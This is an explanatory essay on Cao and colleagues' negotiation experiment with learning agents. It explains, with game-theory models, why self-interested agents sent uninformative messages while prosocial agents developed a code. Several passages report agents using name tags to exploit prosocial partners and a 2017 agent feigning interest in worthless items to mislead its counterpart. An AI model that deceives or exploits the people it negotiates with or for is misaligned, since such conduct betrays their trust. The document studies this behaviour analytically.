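The pool holds up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent's hidden values range from 0 to 10, with at least one above zero. Agent A acts on odd-numbered turns and agent B on even-numbered ones. A proposal lists the items the proposer wants to keep, and the partner gets the rest. If B accepts a proposal from A, the scores are

A's score = a · p

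B's score = b · (i − p)

Here i is the pool, p is the set of items A keeps, and a and b are the two agents' values. The dot means multiplying the number of each item by its value and adding the results. If an agent accepts a proposal that asks for more items than the pool contains, both agents score zero.

At first, every game had a limit of ten turns. Agent A could wait until turn 9 and then demand almost everything, because B had one turn left and could only accept or leave both with nothing. Economists call this the ultimatum game. Under the fixed limit, self-interested pairs that could see each other's proposals took 9.99 turns on average, according to the appendix of Cao and colleagues' paper. To remove A's advantage, the researchers drew a new limit for each game, between 4 and 10 turns and about 7 on average.

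### Three choices on every turn

Each agent is a neural network. On its turn, it receives the pool, its own values, and the partner's latest message and proposal, but no record of earlier turns. It then decides whether to accept the partner's proposal, writes a message and chooses its own proposal. Separate parts of the network produce the message and the proposal, so the two need not match.

A message could contain up to six symbols from a set of 11, which allows more than 1.7 million full-length strings. An agent could have only 1,330 different sets of values, so one message was more than long enough to state them exactly. A single proposal could take only 216 forms, too few to distinguish every set of values.

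Training pushed each agent i toward the policy πᵢ, the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions, that maximizes

E[Rᵢ] + λH(πᵢ)

The first term is the agent's average reward with its current partner. The second keeps the agent trying different actions. H is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the agent's choices are more varied, and λ is the weight on that entropy. Neither term rewards a message for being informative, so a message could raise an agent's reward only by changing what the partner did.

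A self-interested agent's reward was its own score divided by what the whole pool was worth to it. Two prosocial agents both received the sum of their scores divided by the highest possible sum. The self-interested pairs trained for 500,000 rounds of 128 games each, or 64 million games, and the researchers repeated the training from 20 random starting points.

### Accepting a split one cannot see

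Cao and colleagues trained pairs of agents under four conditions, in which each agent could see only its partner's proposals, only its partner's messages, both, or neither. A closed channel delivered the same dummy symbol every turn.

With the proposal channel closed, each agent still chose a proposal on every turn, but its partner could not see it. If the partner accepted, the game divided the items according to that proposal. When agents had only messages, an agent that accepted a proposal was therefore agreeing to a split it could not see. Its only clue to the offer was a string of symbols that the partner could choose freely.

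Accepting blindly is still reasonable, because no split scores below zero and running out of turns always scores zero. But if one agent accepts whatever the other proposes, the other does best by proposing to keep everything. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, describe the original result with neither channel open this way, saying that agent B took nearly all the items. These negotiations lasted 3.00 turns on average, which is consistent with A making an offer, B demanding everything, and A accepting.

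### The scores

The table shows each pair's combined score as a fraction of the best possible total, which the agents reach when every item goes to the agent that values it more. The figures come from Cao and colleagues' games with a random limit.

| What agents could see | Self-interested: combined score | Self-interested: turns | Prosocial: combined score | Prosocial: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
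| Proposals only | 0.87 | 3.55 | 0.93 | 3.10 |
| Messages only | 0.75 | 5.36 | 0.99 | 3.71 |
| Both | 0.87 | 3.43 | 0.92 | 2.98 |
| Neither | 0.77 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 2.27 |

The self-interested agents that could not see proposals scored 0.75 and 0.77, so they showed little sign of coordination. A random value between 0 and 10 averages 5, and the higher of two such values averages about 6.8, so any split that ignores the agents' values earns about 73% of the best total, even if one agent takes everything. If that agent leaves behind the items that are worthless to it, the figure rises to about 80%.

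When the two agents could communicate only through messages, they randomly alternated in taking all the items, and their shares swung back and forth during training. Averaging over many games can make such a pair seem to divide the items evenly, even though individual deals are lopsided.

When self-interested agents could see proposals, they bargained. Each got items worth more than half of the whole pool's value to it, which was possible because they valued the items differently. They also backed down from their opening demands. One agent's final reward was 0.24 below the value of its first proposal, and the other's was 0.18 below.

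In one example, the pool holds five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A values them at 8, 7 and 1, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. A first asks for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, although there is only one strawberry. B asks for four peppers and two cherries. A then drops the strawberries, and B reduces its demand to one cherry. Their demands for cherries now add up to the five available, but they still ask for seven peppers in total when there are only five.

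When proposals were visible, adding messages left the self-interested agents' combined score unchanged at 0.87. Opening the message channel on its own lengthened their negotiations from 3.00 turns to 5.36 but did not improve the deals.

### Why prosocial agents did well even in silence

Prosocial pairs reached 0.95 with no communication, which left messages little room to help. A pair can score nearly that high with a simple rule in which one agent keeps every type of item worth at least 5 to it and leaves the rest to its partner. This rule earns about 93% of the best total on average, although neither agent learns anything about the other's values. The paper does not report whether the agents used a rule like this.

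Messages alone raised the score to 0.99 and made it much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.11. One game between prosocial agents shows how. The pool holds four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A values each of these at 1, 7 and 9 points, and agent B values them at 7, 0 and 10. A first proposes to keep the cherries and the strawberry. B cannot see this proposal and replies with the symbols 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4. With no new information except that message, A then proposes to keep only the cherries, leaving the strawberry to B. This split earns the pair 73 points, which is the most possible and one more than A's first proposal would have earned.

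Prosocial pairs with both channels open scored 0.92, below prosocial pairs with messages alone. Cao and colleagues suspect that training settled on a worse strategy because proposals already had a meaning, a possibility that raises questions about how well these agents could learn. Prosocial pairs with only proposals scored slightly lower than those with no communication, but scored higher when games had a fixed limit of ten turns. The researchers think these pairs were starting to use proposals as a code for their values, much as bridge players use bids to describe their cards.

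### What the messages contained

Scores alone don't show whether agents were communicating. As Lazaridou and Baroni note in their survey, a message channel also adds capacity to the network, which can help it learn even if the messages mean nothing. Cao and colleagues therefore examined the messages themselves.

Most messages from the self-interested agents repeated one fixed symbol, whatever the pool and the agents' values. In the prosocial pair, agent B became the speaker and agent A the listener. A's messages carried no information, as in the example above, where it sent six 3s on both of its turns. B used many different symbols, with some pairs of symbols appearing often and others rarely, a pattern that Cao and colleagues compare to word frequencies in human language. B conveyed its values, and A compared them with its own and worked out the best split.

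The self-interested agents may have repeated one symbol without having learned to keep quiet. In test games, agents always take their most probable action, so an agent that had no use for messages and favored one symbol only slightly would still send it every time. If the symbol counts come from test games, they cannot be used to tell whether the agents were nearly indifferent or strongly preferred one symbol, though the messages are uninformative in both cases.

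The researchers also trained probe classifiers, separate networks for recovering hidden facts from the agents' messages. Each classifier took all the messages and the pool as input, and predicted each item's value to each agent and the number of each item in the accepted proposal. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Messages from | A's values | B's values | Accepted proposal | Accepted proposal, from the pool alone |
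|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested pair | 21% | 25% | 94% | 94% |
| Prosocial pair | 26% | 81% | 80% | 57% |
| Baseline with blank messages and pool | 20% | 20% | 17% | – |

The classifiers recovered the prosocial speaker's values 81% of the time, so the method could find information when it was there. They did little better than the baseline for the self-interested agents.

The self-interested agents' messages did not help a classifier predict the accepted proposal. It was right 94% of the time with the messages, and just as accurate when it saw only the pool of items and a blank message record. The pool was enough because these agents proposed to take all the items on every turn, so the 94% accuracy is not evidence of communication. The prosocial agents' messages, however, raised accuracy by 23 percentage points.

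The 25% figure for B's values is harder to interpret because it is five points above the baseline and the paper gives no margin of error. The difference may be noise, or it may come from the length of the record. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that agents can pass information through the number of turns they take before ending the game, whatever symbols they send. The paper also does not explain why the baseline, a constant guess, was right 20% of the time. If the values were spread evenly from 0 to 10, it would be right about 9% of the time.

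These classifiers test for what Lowe and colleagues call positive signaling, but not for whether the partner used the messages. The prosocial agents' higher scores and A's revised proposal suggest that their partners did use them. The self-interested agents mostly failed the signaling test, so their messages gave their partners almost no information to use.

### A community with name tags

All these agents trained with a single partner. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one central agent with a community of ten others, either one or five of them prosocial and the rest self-interested. Each round, the central agent played a batch of games with one randomly chosen member, and then both learned from the results. Cao and colleagues call the central agent "fixed" because it took part in every game, but it kept learning, unlike the frozen partner of 2017.

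In some runs, the central agent received a name tag identifying its partner. The researchers wanted to know whether a self-interested agent would use the tags to exploit prosocial partners, and whether a prosocial agent would use them to cooperate, so they tested the central agent only with the community's prosocial members.

Name tags helped self-interested agents exploit their partners. With only proposals visible and one prosocial member in the community, a self-interested central agent that moved first obtained 81% of the pool's value to it without tags and 96% with them. When it moved second, tags raised its share from 76% to 95%. With five prosocial members, tags raised its share to 100% whether it moved first or second.

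Cao and colleagues write that tags uniformly improved a self-interested agent's performance, but their figures show no gain with messages alone. In that condition, the central agent took at least 97% without tags and the same share with them.

Prosocial central agents developed an informative language in only one setting, where the central agent moved first, five members were prosocial, only messages were visible and nobody had a name tag. Their combined score was 0.98. The paper says that prosocial agents beat the 0.95 that pairs achieved without communication only when A was the central agent and there were no tags. However, its table also lists scores of 0.97 and 0.96 for two settings with tags. Since the scores alone don't distinguish this setting from the others, the claim that a language developed depends on evidence from the messages.

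The researchers suspect that name tags prevented a language from developing because an agent that could tell prosocial partners from self-interested ones could do reasonably well while ignoring messages, and learning stalled at that point. The central agent's network learned to represent each partner as a list of numbers, and these lists formed separate clusters for prosocial and self-interested partners, even in runs where tags did not improve the score.

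Each partnership developed something closer to its own dialect than to a language shared by the whole community, although the same central agent took part in all of them. Cao and colleagues ranked pairs of adjacent symbols by how often they occurred in the central agent's games with each partner, then compared the rankings. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.27, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

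This experiment does not show whether name tags would help two self-interested agents talk, because the researchers did not test the central agent with self-interested partners.

### The researchers' explanation

Cao and colleagues' results suggested to them that language needs cooperation to emerge, and the empty messages were, in their view, consistent with the economic theory of cheap talk. NeurIPS's *Emergent Communication Workshop* cited the paper as a sign that credible communication among self-interested agents is "no easy feat".

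The researchers describe a general reward in which an agent's own score has weight α and its partner's has weight β, but they tested only the extremes, with α always 1 and β either 0 or 1. Their results therefore cannot show how much weight on the partner's score would be enough to make messages informative, or whether a different game would require any. The message-only result for self-interested agents is also less secure than the rest, because Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce it when they rebuilt the experiment.

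Cao and colleagues also suggest that the messages were empty partly because the agents had no memory of previous games. They draw a comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Rational players who meet once betray each other, but players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate because each can punish a betrayal in a later round. Similarly, an agent that remembered being misled might refuse to cooperate in the next negotiation. Cao and colleagues suspected that this threat would make cheap talk more credible, but did not test it.

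The prosocial pairs also had no memory of earlier games, yet they learned to use messages, so repetition could matter only where the agents' interests conflict. Even there, an agent could punish a false message only if it could detect one. An agent that received only messages never saw the split it had accepted, so it would have had to judge the message from its own score. It would also have needed to know what the message meant, and the symbols had no meaning at the start. Language models begin with a shared language, and *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that free talk raised the joint efficiency of language-model pairs from 18.0% to 63.2% in a competitive game.

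## What does cheap-talk theory predict for these games?

Cao and colleagues thought economic theory could explain why their self-interested agents sent empty messages. They cite Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) as finding that once two agents' interests "diverge by a finite amount, no communication is to be expected". But in Crawford and Sobel's model, a small conflict of interest makes talk vaguer, and only a fairly large one makes it useless. The model is also a poor match for a game in which two agents divide several items. The rules of the 2018 game suggest a different reason for the empty messages.

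### Why exact honesty unravels

The model has a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on it. In the standard example, the sender knows a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sends a free message, and the receiver then chooses an action a, which is also a number. Their payoffs are

Receiver: −(a − θ)²

Sender: −(a − (θ + b))²

The receiver does best by choosing a = θ. The sender would prefer a = θ + b, where b is the bias, and both of them know b. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the model, θ is Sally's ability and b is how much she would like Rayco to overrate her. A higher rating brings a higher wage, but she doesn't want one so high that she ends up in a job she can't do.

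Suppose b is 0.05 and Sally's ability is 0.40. If Rayco believed any number she gave, she would say 0.45. Rayco can work this out, so it would subtract 0.05 from her claim, and she would then say 0.50. However much Rayco subtracts, Sally gains by adding the same amount to her claim. Exact honesty therefore cannot be an equilibrium if there is any bias.

The argument that Sally can't tell Rayco anything assumes that a message must have a precise meaning, as Farrell and Rabin point out. If Rayco understands only "low", "middling" and "high", the smallest exaggeration available to Sally may be too large to tempt her.

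### How vague talk survives

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the sender divides the range of θ into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true value.

Call the boundaries of the intervals x₀ = 0, x₁, x₂ and so on, up to 1. When the receiver learns that θ lies between xᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ, its best action is the midpoint, which is the average of the values that are still possible. A sender whose θ falls exactly on the boundary xᵢ must be indifferent between the messages for the intervals on either side. Otherwise, senders close to the boundary would want to send the wrong message. The boundary sender's ideal action, xᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

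xᵢ + b = ½ [(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ)/2 + (xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so messages become vaguer in the direction in which the sender wants to exaggerate. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, their lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. These must add up to 1:

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

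Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so Sally can use at most three. The lowest has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and the others have lengths of about 0.333 and 0.533. The cut points are near 0.133 and 0.467, and Rayco responds to the three messages by rating Sally at 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. If her ability is 0.40, she would like a rating of 0.45. She tells the truth because the resulting rating of 0.300 is only 0.15 too low, while claiming to be in the top interval would get her 0.733, which is 0.283 too high.

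The table applies the same formula to other biases. The last column compares the receiver's average squared error with its error when it hears nothing useful.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cut points | Reduction in the receiver's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
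| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

An equilibrium with one interval is babbling, because the only message is that θ lies between 0 and 1. It exists for every bias b. When b is 1/4 or more, no equilibrium can have two intervals, so babbling is the only equilibrium.

So Cao and colleagues' statement is right about exact honesty, which any bias rules out, but not about communication in general. With a finite bias of 0.05, three vague messages still remove most of the receiver's error. Empty messages don't prove that the bias was large, because with b = 0.05 Sally and Rayco could settle on three intervals, on two with a cut at 0.40, or on babbling. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect the informative outcome, but only when players must use monotonic strategies, which roughly means that higher messages go with higher values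 of θ and lead to higher actions.

### Why item division is different

The item-division game has no obvious b. Suppose agent B could decide how many peppers to give agent A. If peppers are worth anything to A, it wants all of them, whether each is worth 1 point or 10. A's ideal action doesn't change with the truth, so A would always make whatever claim got it the most peppers. No message is credible, as in the version of Sally's story in which she wants the demanding job whatever her ability.

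The receiver's interests differ too. Rayco wants to rate Sally correctly for its own sake, but B gains nothing from giving A peppers just because A likes them, and would want to know A's values only if that helped B get a better deal. Both agents also have private information and either can refuse a deal, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model one side has all the information and the other makes the only decision.

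In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) study a setting closer to bargaining, in which a buyer and a seller exchange free messages, the seller posts binding prices, and the buyer decides what to buy. They prove that with only one good, talk cannot help either side. For every equilibrium with informative messages, there is another in which the messages are uninformative and each side's expected payoff is unchanged.

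In one of their examples, a good is worth $100 to 5% of buyers, $50 to 30% and $10 to the remaining 65%. It costs the seller $40 with probability 40% and otherwise nothing. Without talk, the seller always charges $50, so the $10 buyers never buy, even when the good costs nothing to supply. Both sides would gain on average if the $50 buyers identified themselves. The seller could then charge everyone else $10 when the good cost nothing and $100 when it cost $40. Average profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60, and the buyer's average gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a $50 buyer who admits it pays the full $50 and gains nothing, while one who poses as another type gains $24 on average. All buyers would therefore send the same message, and the seller would learn nothing from it.

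### How far talk can go in bargaining

Changing how the price is set would not entirely remove this problem. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for a good, and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both. Then no voluntary procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade in equilibrium without an outside subsidy. This holds for any sequence of offers and messages, including unlimited cheap talk. One way to give both sides a reason to be honest is to give each the full gain from a trade, but that requires twice the gain the trade produces.

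If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure captures 84% of the available gains. Under this procedure, the buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than 1/4. They can achieve this by naming prices simultaneously and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Both sides shade their prices in their own favor, and the seller never asks for less than 1/4, so a buyer with a value below 1/4 knows no trade will happen.

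*Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that talk before the offers can still make a difference. In its model, the buyer and seller can say how keen they are before they bargain. A buyer who sounds keen encourages the seller to negotiate seriously but should expect to pay more. Buyers who value the good highly care most about getting a deal, while those who value it less care more about the price, so both groups can have reason to be honest about how keen they are. This doesn't conflict with Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's result, because here the seller doesn't dictate the price. The talk can change who trades with whom and on what terms, but it cannot raise the average gains above Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit.

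People often do better than the equilibrium limit. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), pairs who talked before making offers beat the limit, especially when they met face to face, by agreeing on a single price that reflected both of their values. In a similar game in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003), pairs who could communicate first captured 98% of the gains.

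There is also evidence from a real market, eBay's German site, which in May 2016 began to let desktop users, but not mobile users, attach a short message to an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, estimate that negotiations failed 14% less often among people who used messages. The effect grew over the first four weeks as regular sellers seemed to learn what to write.

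Farrell and Rabin think people exceed the limit because some of them tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. An agent that learns only from its own score has no incentive to do this, so the theory may describe such an agent better than it describes people.

However, the theorem doesn't give a target for the item-division game, because it assumes that the two sides can pay each other money, and these agents can compensate each other only with items. The 84% also isn't comparable with the 0.87 that the self-interested agents scored when they could see proposals, because the 84% is a share of the gains from trade and the 0.87 is a share of the best combined score.

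### Why rankings are easier to believe

Cheap talk is more likely to be credible when there are several things to talk about. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, give the example of a professor who is so eager to find jobs for students that no employer believes any praise for a single student. The professor can still credibly say which of two students is better, because ranking one higher means ranking the other lower, so the professor can't exaggerate both.

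They prove that a full ranking is an equilibrium under two conditions. First, each side must care about all the issues in the same way and have no prior reason to expect one to rank higher than another. Second, both sides must benefit more from a high action on an issue when its true value is high. The result holds however large the sender's bias on each issue is. In the example with uniform values and squared errors, ranking two issues removes a third of the receiver's squared error, and ranking three removes half. These reductions hold even when b is above 1/4 and the sender could say nothing credible about any issue on its own.

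A small item-division game shows why. Two agents divide two items. Each values one item at 8 points and the other at 2, and neither knows which item the other prefers. Each agent names a favorite. If they name different items, each gets the one it named. If they name the same item, a coin toss decides who gets it, and the other agent gets the remaining item. The table gives an agent's average score.

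| Partner names | Agent names its 8-point item | Agent names its 2-point item |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's 8-point item | 5 | 2 |
| The agent's 2-point item | 8 | 5 |
| Either, with equal probability | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Telling the truth earns an agent 6.5 points on average, and lying earns it 3.5. The 3-point difference is the same whichever item its partner names, so the agent doesn't need to trust its partner or know what the partner is likely to want. If the agents ignored each other and always tossed a coin, each would average 5. Honest talk also gives the pair the highest possible total.

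The result depends on the rule that each agent gets one item, because an agent that could take both would. The result also depends on how the ranking is used. A false ranking hurts the agent here because it gets the item it named, but lying might help if the agent could later "give up" that item in return for something else.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh also find that rankings can lose credibility when the issues differ too much, as when a salesperson earns a larger commission on one product. The issues in the 2018 game can differ this way because the pool may contain five peppers and only one strawberry. An agent that values each pepper at 4 points and each strawberry at 9 prefers a strawberry to one pepper, but it prefers all five peppers, worth 20 points, to the strawberry. A useful ranking would have to compare all the peppers with the strawberry.

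A ranking can be credible in a sale too. In another of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, a dealer has one car, either red or blue, and the buyer states a favorite color before learning which it is. Half of the buyers will buy only a car in their favorite color, while the rest will pay nearly as much for the other. The dealer can use the statement to judge when to lower the price. The statement raises the dealer's average profit from $8 to $9 and the buyer's average gain from $0.50 to $2. But the incentive to be honest is weak, because with these figures buyers who would accept either color do equally well on average if they lie.

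### Why claims of strong interest are harder to believe

A ranking shows which item an agent prefers but not by how much. Suppose only half of the agents in the small game value the items at 8 and 2, and the others value them at 6 and 4. When one agent of each kind wants the same item, the pair's total is 12 if the 8–2 agent gets it and 8 if the 6–4 agent does. The agents could try to get the higher total by each saying whether the item matters a lot to them. If only one says it does, that agent gets the item. Otherwise, they flip a coin.

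This rule gives a 6–4 agent a reason to lie, because lying gains it a point on average whatever its partner says. If the partner says the item matters a lot, the agent gets 4 points by being honest and an average of 5 by lying. If the partner says the item doesn't matter much, the agent gets an average of 5 by being honest and 6 by lying. Soon every agent claims that the item matters a lot, so the claim carries no information and the coin decides as before.

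Feigned interest relies on this kind of claim. When the 2017 agent added the worthless books to its opening demand, it didn't have to claim less interest in the hats. If it had needed to choose between them, asking for the books would have risked a deal worth nothing to it. In Gratch and colleagues' fruit example, the woman's lie similarly hides how much more the apples matter to her without requiring her to rank the oranges first.

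According to Ausubel and colleagues, bargainers may have to go through costly disputes to show credibly that their position is strong. Holding out puts the deal at risk, which merely saying "I need the books" does not.

### Hidden proposals leave messages with little to do

The table shows what to expect in the 2018 game if each agent finds its best strategy and treats every game as a separate encounter.

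| What agents can see | Self-interested agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Each proposes to keep everything | Each has to divide the items without knowing its partner's values |
| Messages only | Each proposes to keep everything, so neither has a use for the other's values | Informative talk is an equilibrium, and so is babbling |
| Proposals only | Offers can convey information, and they are binding | Offers can also serve as a code for values |
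| Both | Informative talk is possible but not guaranteed | Informative talk is an equilibrium, and so is babbling |

Suppose that the agents have only messages, agent A makes a hidden proposal to keep the items p, and B accepts with probability q. A's expected score is

q × (a · p)

where a is A's values for the items. A's message might affect q, but p cannot, because B doesn't see it. So whatever q is, as long as it is above zero, A does best by keeping everything it values. Nothing that B could tell A about B's own values would change this.

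If an honest referee announced both agents' values before each game, the agents would have no reason to distrust the information, but a self-interested agent would still propose to keep everything. The messages were useless here because the information, even if true, would not have changed what the listener did.

Messages on other subjects would hardly be more credible. A would like B to believe that A's proposal leaves B the cherries, whether or not it does. The agents might also use messages to settle which of them should accept. If both propose to keep everything, the one that accepts gets nothing and the other gets the whole pool. Each agent would therefore like its partner to think it will never give in, so neither has a reason to believe the other. The agents' values don't affect this contest, because Cao and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the whole pool was worth 1 to every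 self-interested agent.

The evidence mostly fits the argument, since the self-interested agents proposed on every turn to take everything. But the argument doesn't explain why they negotiated for longer when they could send messages.

The argument also doesn't predict whether an agent will ask for items that are worthless to it. About a quarter of the possible sets of values include at least one zero, and an agent loses nothing by leaving those items to its partner. The 2018 agents asked for them anyway, and these requests cannot have been feints because nobody could see them. They show that agents trained on their own scores may ask for worthless items simply because nothing discourages it, which is one of the innocent explanations for the 2017 agent's interest in the books.

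Repeated encounters could change the prediction. If B kept getting nothing from A, it might stop accepting, and A would then have a reason to leave something for B. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser found that talk can become useful even with one good if the buyer and seller play repeatedly. This gives some support to Cao and colleagues' suspicion that their agents' lack of memory contributed to the result.

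A prosocial agent scored best when each item went to whichever agent valued it more, so it needed to know its partner's values to make a good hidden proposal. Its partner had no incentive to misstate them. The prosocial reward therefore removed the speaker's incentive to mislead and gave the listener a reason to use the messages. Comparing self-interested and prosocial agents cannot show which of these changes made the messages informative.

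### Visible proposals make informative talk possible

When B can see a proposal, it can refuse a bad one. A then has a selfish reason to learn what B wants, because giving up something A values little may win B's agreement.

Suppose the pool contains a hat, a book and a ball. A values the hat at 6 and the other two items at 2 each. B values the hat at 0, either the book or the ball at 8, and the remaining item at 2, but A doesn't know which one B prefers. Suppose also that A is prepared to give up one item. If B names the item it prefers and A offers it, both score 8. B has no reason to lie, since naming the wrong item would earn it 2 points instead of 8. A has no reason to ignore B, since A values the book and the ball equally and B is more likely to accept the one it prefers. This is an informative equilibrium between two purely self-interested agents.

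Babbling is an equilibrium here too. B could also be tempted to say that it needs both items. That is a claim about how much the items matter, and A would have little reason to believe it.

The messages may also be redundant, because B could tell A the same thing with a binding proposal to keep only the ball. Agents that can already communicate through proposals have less to gain from working out what arbitrary symbols mean.

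It is hard to predict how much informative talk could add in the full game, which has three types of item, hidden values on both sides and up to ten turns. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that even in the simpler case of one sender and one receiver, it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does, so no known method can decide this quickly for every large game.

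The benefit of cheap talk could be small, and it could go to only one side. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser give an example with two goods in which the seller asks the buyer which one they value more before posting prices. The answer is informative, and the seller's average profit rises from $335 to $339. But the buyer's average gain falls from $15 to $11. The buyer would rather keep quiet, but the seller can treat silence as a particular answer.

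In the 2018 experiment, adding messages to visible proposals did not change the self-interested agents' combined score. Babbling would produce this result, but so could messages that helped one agent at the other's expense, or a gain as small as the one in the seller's example, which would barely show in scores given to two decimal places.

Cao and colleagues' analysis of the messages doesn't settle the matter. The self-interested agents in it always asked for everything, which suggests that it covers only games with hidden proposals. The paper has no comparable analysis of self-interested agents' messages when both channels were open, although they could have had a reason to talk in that condition.

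## Did the silent agents withhold information, or fail to learn to talk?

Self-interested agents might send empty messages for two reasons. One is strategic silence, in which the agents do at least as well by telling each other nothing, so training does not reward them for talking. The other is a learning failure, in which both would gain from talking but never learn a shared code. In the 2018 games with only messages, a self-interested listener had no use for its partner's values because nobody could see its proposals. The two explanations therefore compete mainly where honest information could have changed what the listener did.

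If the agents were withholding information strategically, the silence should disappear when they share a reward, because they then have no reason to hide anything from each other. A failure to learn doesn't depend on conflict, so it should also occur among agents that share a reward, at least in some training runs.

The shared-reward test is more conclusive when the agents stay silent. If talk would help them and they still don't use it, they must have had trouble learning. If they do talk, the silence of self-interested agents could still be a learning failure, because sharing a reward also makes a code easier to learn. The speaker scores more whenever the listener makes better use of a message.

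### The prosocial agents missed a better strategy

The prosocial pairs trained by Cao and colleagues reached 0.99 of the best combined score with messages alone, so the same networks and symbols could produce a working code. With both messages and proposals, however, prosocial pairs scored 0.92, below the 0.95 they scored with no communication and close to the 0.93 they scored with proposals alone.

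Adding a second channel cannot lower the best score a pair could reach, because the agents are free to ignore it. A prosocial pair with both channels could have ignored the proposals, used the same code as the pairs that had only messages, and scored 0.99. Since the two agents had the same reward, a conflict of interest cannot explain why they fell short of that score.

Cao and colleagues blamed optimization. They thought the ready-made meaning of proposals led the pair to a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a much better strategy exists. They expected better optimization to bring the score close to what the agents achieved with messages alone.

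The gap between 0.92 and 0.95 is weaker evidence than the gap between 0.92 and 0.99. Each average covers 128 games from each of 20 training runs, and individual games had a standard deviation of about 0.11 in both of the lower-scoring conditions. Games from the same run share the same two agents, so the typical error in these averages depends on how much of the variation is between runs. It would be about 0.002 if all 2,560 games were independent, and about 0.025 in the worst case, where all the variation is between runs. In that case, a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance, but a difference of 0.07 would still be hard to dismiss.

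Self-interest may not explain why messages didn't help the self-interested pairs with both channels. Prosocial agents had good reason to talk, but they apparently made little use of messages in the same condition. In the community experiment, too, prosocial agents mostly failed to develop a language. The self-interested agents may have had the same difficulty learning to talk, a motive for silence, or both.

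In the condition with messages alone, however, the prosocial pairs learned a code and the self-interested pairs didn't, so the reward must have caused the difference.

### Why neither agent can easily go first

A small example shows why a code is hard to learn even when it would benefit both agents. A speaker sees which of two equally likely situations holds and sends one of two symbols. A listener receives the symbol and picks one of two actions. Both score 1 if the action suits the situation and 0 otherwise.

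Suppose the speaker sends the "right" symbol for the situation with probability ½ + s, and the listener responds to a symbol with the "right" action with probability ½ + l. If s and l are both zero, the speaker is babbling and the listener is ignoring it. The action suits the situation when both agents get it right or both get it wrong, so the average score is

(½ + s)(½ + l) + (½ − s)(½ − l) = ½ + 2sl

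The score rises at a rate of 2l as the speaker increases s, and at a rate of 2s as the listener increases l. The speaker therefore gains nothing by being more informative when l is zero, and the listener gains nothing by paying attention when s is zero. Both values are close to zero at the start of training, so both agents get a tiny learning signal.

In this example, the agents can start to communicate by chance. Once s and l are both slightly positive, increasing either one raises the reward. In a less evenly balanced game, a chance start may not be enough. If the first situation holds 70% of the time, a listener with no information should always choose the first action. The second symbol makes the second action worth choosing only if the speaker sends the right symbol more than 70% of the time. A weaker code adds nothing to the reward, so neither agent has a reason to strengthen it.

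*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes this trap in general terms. If a task has a single best strategy without communication, a listener should ignore a speaker whose messages are nearly random. They add that the usual bonus for varied behavior makes the problem worse, because it pushes the speaker's messages back toward randomness. Cao and colleagues trained their agents with such a bonus.

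Training can also push the speaker back toward babbling when the agents' interests conflict. If the listener would use the information to the speaker's disadvantage, the speaker's score falls as its messages become more informative. The result looks the same as when the signal was too weak to learn from.

### Rewards for speaking and listening

Eccles and colleagues tested whether encouraging one side to use messages would get communication started. In their first game, a speaker and a listener each see a picture of a handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener must name the sum of the two digits. If the listener is right, both score 1. Without information from the speaker, the listener can be right only 10% of the time.

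Eccles and colleagues added two training signals, which were only meant to get the agents to start using the channel. The signal for speakers encouraged messages that varied overall but depended on what the speaker saw. The signal for listeners encouraged them to act differently when they received a message than they would have without it. Neither signal assigned meanings to symbols or rewarded useful responses. The researchers note that most ways of responding to a message hurt the score, especially before the speaker has developed a good code.

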